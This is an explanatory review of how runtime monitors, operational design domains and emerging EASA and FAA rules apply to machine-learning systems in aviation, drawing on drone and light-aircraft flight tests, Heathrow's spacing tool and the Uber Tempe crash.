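Most of the evidence on unfamiliar approaches comes from recorded flights and simulations, such as the SafeOPS trials with tower controllers. There seem to be no published flight tests of a runtime monitor for a trajectory or timing model. The closest are tests of two camera systems, one on a drone and one on a light aircraft. Their developers had to answer questions that apply to any approach model, including where to set the limits and how many good predictions to reject.

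### A landing monitor on a drone

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a DLR system for future air taxis. A neural network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, so that the aircraft can abandon its landing if anyone is there.

The operational design domain (ODD) monitor has four sub-monitors. They check that the aircraft is 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flies no faster than 10 metres per second, keeps its camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and stays inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the area for each part of the mission. The team based these limits on the training data and engineering judgement.

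A separate out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, the same four properties that Dario and colleagues used for runway images. It compares these values with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training images. The system treats the network's output as reliable only if both monitors accept the image.

In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone 12 times at Cochstedt airport in Germany, with mannequins in place of people. The team deliberately made six of these flights outside the operational design domain (ODD), for example at a height of 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens blurred the picture. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random, which contained 684 figures.

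| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The improvement is large, but the team chose conditions well beyond the limits. It planned no flights between 50 and 80 metres, or between 10 and 15 metres per second, so the test shows little about whether the limits are in the right place. A monitor with a height limit of 70 metres might have performed just as well.

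Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct detections the monitor rejected, but their results limit the possible range. The network found 51% of all 684 figures, or about 349, and 87% of those inside the ODD. At most about 400 figures can have been inside, since 87% of a larger number would exceed 349. At least 280 figures, or 41%, were therefore in images that the ODD monitor would reject. If 400 were inside, the network found none of the others, so the monitor rejected no correct detections. If only 300 were inside, the monitor rejected about 88 correct detections, a quarter of the total.

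The edge measure made the blur easy to detect, as it was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. The other three measures barely changed. Torens and colleagues tested only one strong blur, analysed it after the flight, and don't report how much the tape worsened the network's detections. Dario and colleagues found that a different blur got past a monitor of the same kind.

The monitor had no connection to the autopilot. In the planned design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot, who can always see the camera picture, then decides what to do. The flights did not test how well pilots make that decision.

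The checks on height, speed and position would work the same way for a trajectory model, but the image checks have no direct equivalent.

### Runway guidance on a light aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a test of a camera system, built by the Swiss company Daedalean, that guides a pilot to the runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. One network finds the runway in the picture and another extracts its outline. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position from the outline and the runway's width, which comes from a database.

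In March 2021 a Cessna 182 flew 18 approaches in Florida on two flights, with FAA staff on board. The team expected guidance from about 2 nautical miles to 0.3 miles from the runway. Some approaches included sharp turns, steep descents or fading light.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway in deliberately sharp turns |
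| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Useful guidance, but from a shorter distance as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Good on an 8-degree descent by day, none in low light |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | Good on two approaches, none on two others |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | Good despite severe glare, with a small position error on the first approach |

On the two failed approaches to Vero Beach 12L, the system detected several runways, including a parallel runway that came into view first, and could not identify the correct one. Its uncertainty estimate became very high and it gave no guidance. A fallback should withhold guidance in this situation, although the pilot still had to land without help.

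The error on runway 12R had a different cause. The database gave a slightly wrong width for the runway. A runway of width *W* at distance *d* fills an angle of about *W*/*d* in the picture, so the system calculates

*d* = *W* / angle

If the database listed a 32-metre runway as 30 metres wide, the calculated distance and height would be 6% too low. The descent angle would still be right because it depends only on the ratio of height to distance. In the test, the angle did stay within 0.3 degrees. No monitor of the images could detect this error because the images would be normal. A time-to-fly model would have the same weakness if its database gave the wrong position for the runway threshold.

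Away from any airport, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

The evidence on low light is mixed. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system gave useful guidance even when the runway was barely visible, and that it always engaged more than a mile out during the evening approaches to Sebastian. They also report that the FAA pilots said the system did not detect the runway in the evening, although the pilots could see it. The pilots may have meant the final landing at Melbourne, when the system was well outside its intended conditions and did not engage at all. The camera's short exposure also made its pictures darker than what the pilots saw.

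These flights did not test OOD detection, because the detector was unfinished and the team had switched it off. In a later test on recorded images, it had a recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.986. Recall rose as the team loosened the threshold, so a true positive must be a runway image that the detector accepted. The detector rejected 3.6% of runway images, and 1.4% of the images it accepted were not of runways. Most of the wrongly rejected runways were very close, very distant or hard to see.

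Those figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the threshold on the same images. The unfamiliar images were also false detections, such as the river, rather than runways at new airports. The second network's errors were more biased on runways left out of training than on familiar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues excluded one runway from their performance calculation because its errors were so biased, most likely for lack of training data. An airport considering the system would want to know how it performs on runways like that one.

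### Heathrow's spacing tool

London Heathrow has used Intelligent Approach, a spacing tool from NATS and Leidos, daily since 2015. According to International Airport Review, its time-based spacing has cut headwind delays by more than 60%.

In December 2024 NATS added pairwise separation, which uses the characteristics of each aircraft type. Controllers had previously used six categories of aircraft, based on weight and wake, which give 36 combinations of leader and follower. Fifty types would give 2,500 combinations, many of them rare.

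| Heathrow arrivals | January to May 2024 | January to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Landings per hour, 6 to 10 am | 39.32 | 40.57 |
| Arrivals with no delay | 17.8% | 24.0% |
| Average delay | 5.55 minutes | 4.46 minutes |

The higher landing rate means an average gap of 88.7 seconds between landings instead of 91.6. The comparison covers two different winters and springs, so weather may explain part of the improvement. A NATS manager acknowledges that many factors affect performance. Toronto also uses the tool, and in May 2025 NATS announced a contract for three Saudi airports.

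International Airport Review describes the time-based spacing as "dynamically calculated", which could mean that it comes from a physical formula, a table of averages or a model trained on past flights. The article does not specify which, or explain how the tool handles missing or extreme wind measurements. It gives figures for delay and emissions but none for wake encounters, go-arounds or lost separation. Heathrow's experience is good evidence that controllers can work with time-based spacing for years, but it provides no evidence on how learned models perform outside their training data.

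A perfect safety record would also be weak evidence that the tool is safe in rare conditions. Heathrow has roughly 240,000 landings a year in normal times, or about 2.4 million in ten years. If there were no wake accidents in that time, the accident rate could be put below about 1.2 per million landings with 95% confidence. But if extreme winds affect one landing in 1,000, only 2,400 of those landings would have tested the tool in them, and the same calculation would show only that the accident rate in such winds is below about one in 800.

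A road accident shows how path prediction can fail when a system's design leaves out a behaviour. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and after each switch it ignored her earlier movement when predicting her path. The person meant to supervise the car was looking at a phone. Much of this is specific to cars, including the few seconds available, but a model predicting an approach can also keep issuing new, plausible paths while the actual movement contradicts each one. If an aircraft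 repeatedly leaves its predicted path, the system should fall back, even if the latest prediction looks normal.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed expectations for learned systems in aviation. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work as a team with one (Level 2). The paper's worked examples include a model that predicts climb and descent rates and a tool for time-based separation, so trajectory and timing models are within its scope.

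The concept paper distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of its learned component. The DLR drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but its network was designed only for 20 to 50 metres and 10 metres per second. EASA expects the developer to specify each ODD parameter's range and distribution, and how the permitted range of one parameter depends on another. For a time-to-fly model, a 35-knot wind from the west might be acceptable on a runway whose data include many westerly gales, but not on another runway.

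EASA also expects the data to be complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole ODD, while representative data also match how often each condition occurs. Balduzzi and colleagues checked completeness by dividing each of three position measurements into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 boxes. About 700 boxes contained data, and the empty ones corresponded to dangerous positions where images were hard to collect.

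Matching ordinary traffic can conflict with covering rare conditions. If strong headwinds occur 1% of the time, a representative set of 10,000 flights has only 100 flights with such winds. Adding 1,000 more lets a developer train and test the model better in strong wind, but the set then no longer matches ordinary traffic. To correct for this, the developer can keep the natural frequencies in the final test set or weight the results.

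Torens and colleagues quote the concept paper's objectives on monitoring. The table applies them to a time-to-fly model.

| Objective | Example for a time-to-fly model |
|---|---|
| Monitor whether inputs are within the specified range and distribution | Reject a headwind above the limit, or an unusual combination of height and distance |
| Monitor whether outputs are within performance limits | Compare the predicted time with distance divided by ground speed |
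| Monitor whether outputs reach the specified level of confidence | Reject a prediction whose interval is too wide |
| Tell the user about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | Announce that predictions are unavailable before the next aircraft reaches the final approach |
| Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Store the inputs, the prediction, any rejection and the actual landing time |

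The developer must then judge whether the remaining risk requires an additional layer of protection. EASA anticipates that this layer would disable the learned component and switch to a recovery function. COAST's selector does something similar when it switches to wider spacing.

Torens and colleagues point out that the recovery function also makes it necessary to decide when the learned component may resume. Suppose the limit is a 25-knot headwind and the wind varies between 24 and 26 knots. The spacing tool would keep switching between two distances, which could confuse controllers more than either distance alone. A simple remedy is to stop using the model above 25 knots and resume only below 22. If the wind often exceeds the limit, the model will be unavailable much of the time, and the developer needs either a wider ODD or a better fallback.

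In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. SafeOPS's go-around warnings at 2 miles would not give controllers a realistic role in preventing a conflict, because by then they could no longer change their plan.

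### What is binding and what is proposed

EASA may refer to its concept paper in the conditions it sets for a particular certification project, so a developer could have to meet some of the paper's objectives to get a product approved. The paper is not law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance at this stage.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. EASA describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also allows "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. A timing model could be tested this way by running it alongside an existing spacing tool,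 with its predictions recorded but hidden from controllers.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants strict limits on "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or trace. Such limits would favour models like COAST's linear regression over a large neural network, even if the network were more accurate.

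Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA had also promised a second proposal during 2026, to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, but had not published it by then. The second proposal matters more for approach models because the first does not set out how air traffic control providers, airports or airlines would apply the specifications. In its terms of reference, EASA plans to start with the domains named in Article 108 of the AI Act and leave others, such as airports, for later.

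In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

| Document | Status at the latest report |
|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Law since August 2024, with obligations phased in |
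| Existing aviation safety rules | Law, with or without machine learning |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's response to comments |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026, not published by 10 September |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed in August 2026 |

The AI Act affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation safety regulation. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) recorded the outcome of Parliament's first reading of a regulation that amends both laws to simplify the rules on AI.

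Safety rules already require some of what EASA proposes. For example, the certification specification for large aircraft requires a manufacturer to identify the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. But these rules were not written for a component whose behaviour depends on its training data.

### The FAA and the joint industry standard

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report from July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues warn that existing certification standards may be inadequate for machine-learning systems. The FAA and NASA are considering "Overarching Properties" as a basis for an alternative way to show that such systems comply with safety rules.

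The first of the three properties, intent, means that the specified behaviour is what users and safety require. The second, correctness, means that the product behaves as specified in all foreseeable operating conditions. The third, innocuity, means that anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity, meaning that any behaviour of the product outside its specification is harmless, is the hardest property to show for a learned model. A time-to-fly model specified for headwinds of up to 25 knots still returns a prediction at 45 knots. The developer could argue that this prediction is harmless only by showing that a monitor reliably blocks it or that the fallback makes it irrelevant.

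Paul and colleagues applied the properties to a hypothetical camera system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway centreline after touchdown. They assigned it the strictest assurance level, which is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. An earlier study had examined a system whose failure would have only minor consequences. They conclude that the approach is promising but needs further work. Their report is not FAA policy, so developers do not have to follow it.

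Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, in the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07. The FAA's involvement makes some agreement between the two authorities likely, but it does not commit the FAA to the European rules.

Industry is writing its own standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, through a joint group of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. Under DO-178C, the existing standard for airborne software, developers trace each piece of code to a requirement, but a trained model's behaviour comes from its data as well as its code. EASA plans to use the new standard when it completes its list of acceptable methods. In September 2025, Torens and colleagues described the standard as still in preparation, and EASA's September 2026 summary of its work does not mention it. Once finished, the standard would still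 need an authority's acceptance to become a recognised route to approval.

### Requirements without an accepted test

EASA's concept paper, which tells developers to define an ODD, gives little guidance on how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining the ODD as a key remaining challenge, along with tracing the whole system's operating conditions to the learned component and its networks. No accepted test shows that an ODD lists every condition that matters, including easily overlooked ones such as the runway closure at JFK.

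EASA asks developers to monitor both the range and distribution of inputs, but there is also no agreed score, threshold or maximum rate of false rejections. A developer could therefore satisfy the wording with a monitor that rejects almost nothing, or with one that rejects too many correct outputs to be practical, as the combined monitors of Dario and colleagues do.

Statistical guarantees are more precise, but they depend on the monitor. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint EASA and Daedalean report, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call it an "essential prerequisite" that new inputs match the distribution identified during development.

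Balduzzi and colleagues worked out what such a guarantee would require for their runway system. They expressed each error as a multiple of the network's predicted standard deviation and bounded the difference between the average error on test images and the true average. For the very high confidence they wanted, the margin is about

5.8 × *σ* / √*n*

where *σ* is the spread of these errors and *n* is the number of test images. With a cautious *σ* of 5 and a million images, the margin is 0.029. They did not have a million test images, so they assumed that their smaller validation set was typical. Collecting that many would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

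The formula treats the images as independent. But an aircraft at 80 knots takes 77 seconds to fly from 2 miles to 0.3 miles, and in that time a camera recording six images a second takes about 460 pictures of the same runway. At that rate, a million images would come from fewer than 2,200 approaches. If all the images from one approach had the same error, the margin would be 0.62, more than 20 times larger. The appropriate margin lies between these two values, and regulators have not settled how a developer should calculate it. Overlapping stretches of one flight's trajectory raise the same problem.

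EASA's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, studied methods for testing how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and how robust models are to disturbances. These methods could become accepted tests, but the concept paper describes their use only as anticipated.

Monitoring in service is the least settled requirement. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. It does not specify how large a decline should lead the operator to stop using the system, or how quickly the operator must notice it. For a spacing tool with a 2% error limit, an operator could reasonably stop using the tool after two errors in 20 landings or wait for ten in 100. Under the first rule, the operator would often stop using a model that met the limit, because about 6% of groups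 of 20 landings would contain two or more errors even at a true error rate of 2%. This would almost never happen under the second rule, but many more aircraft would land before the operator stopped using a model that no longer worked.
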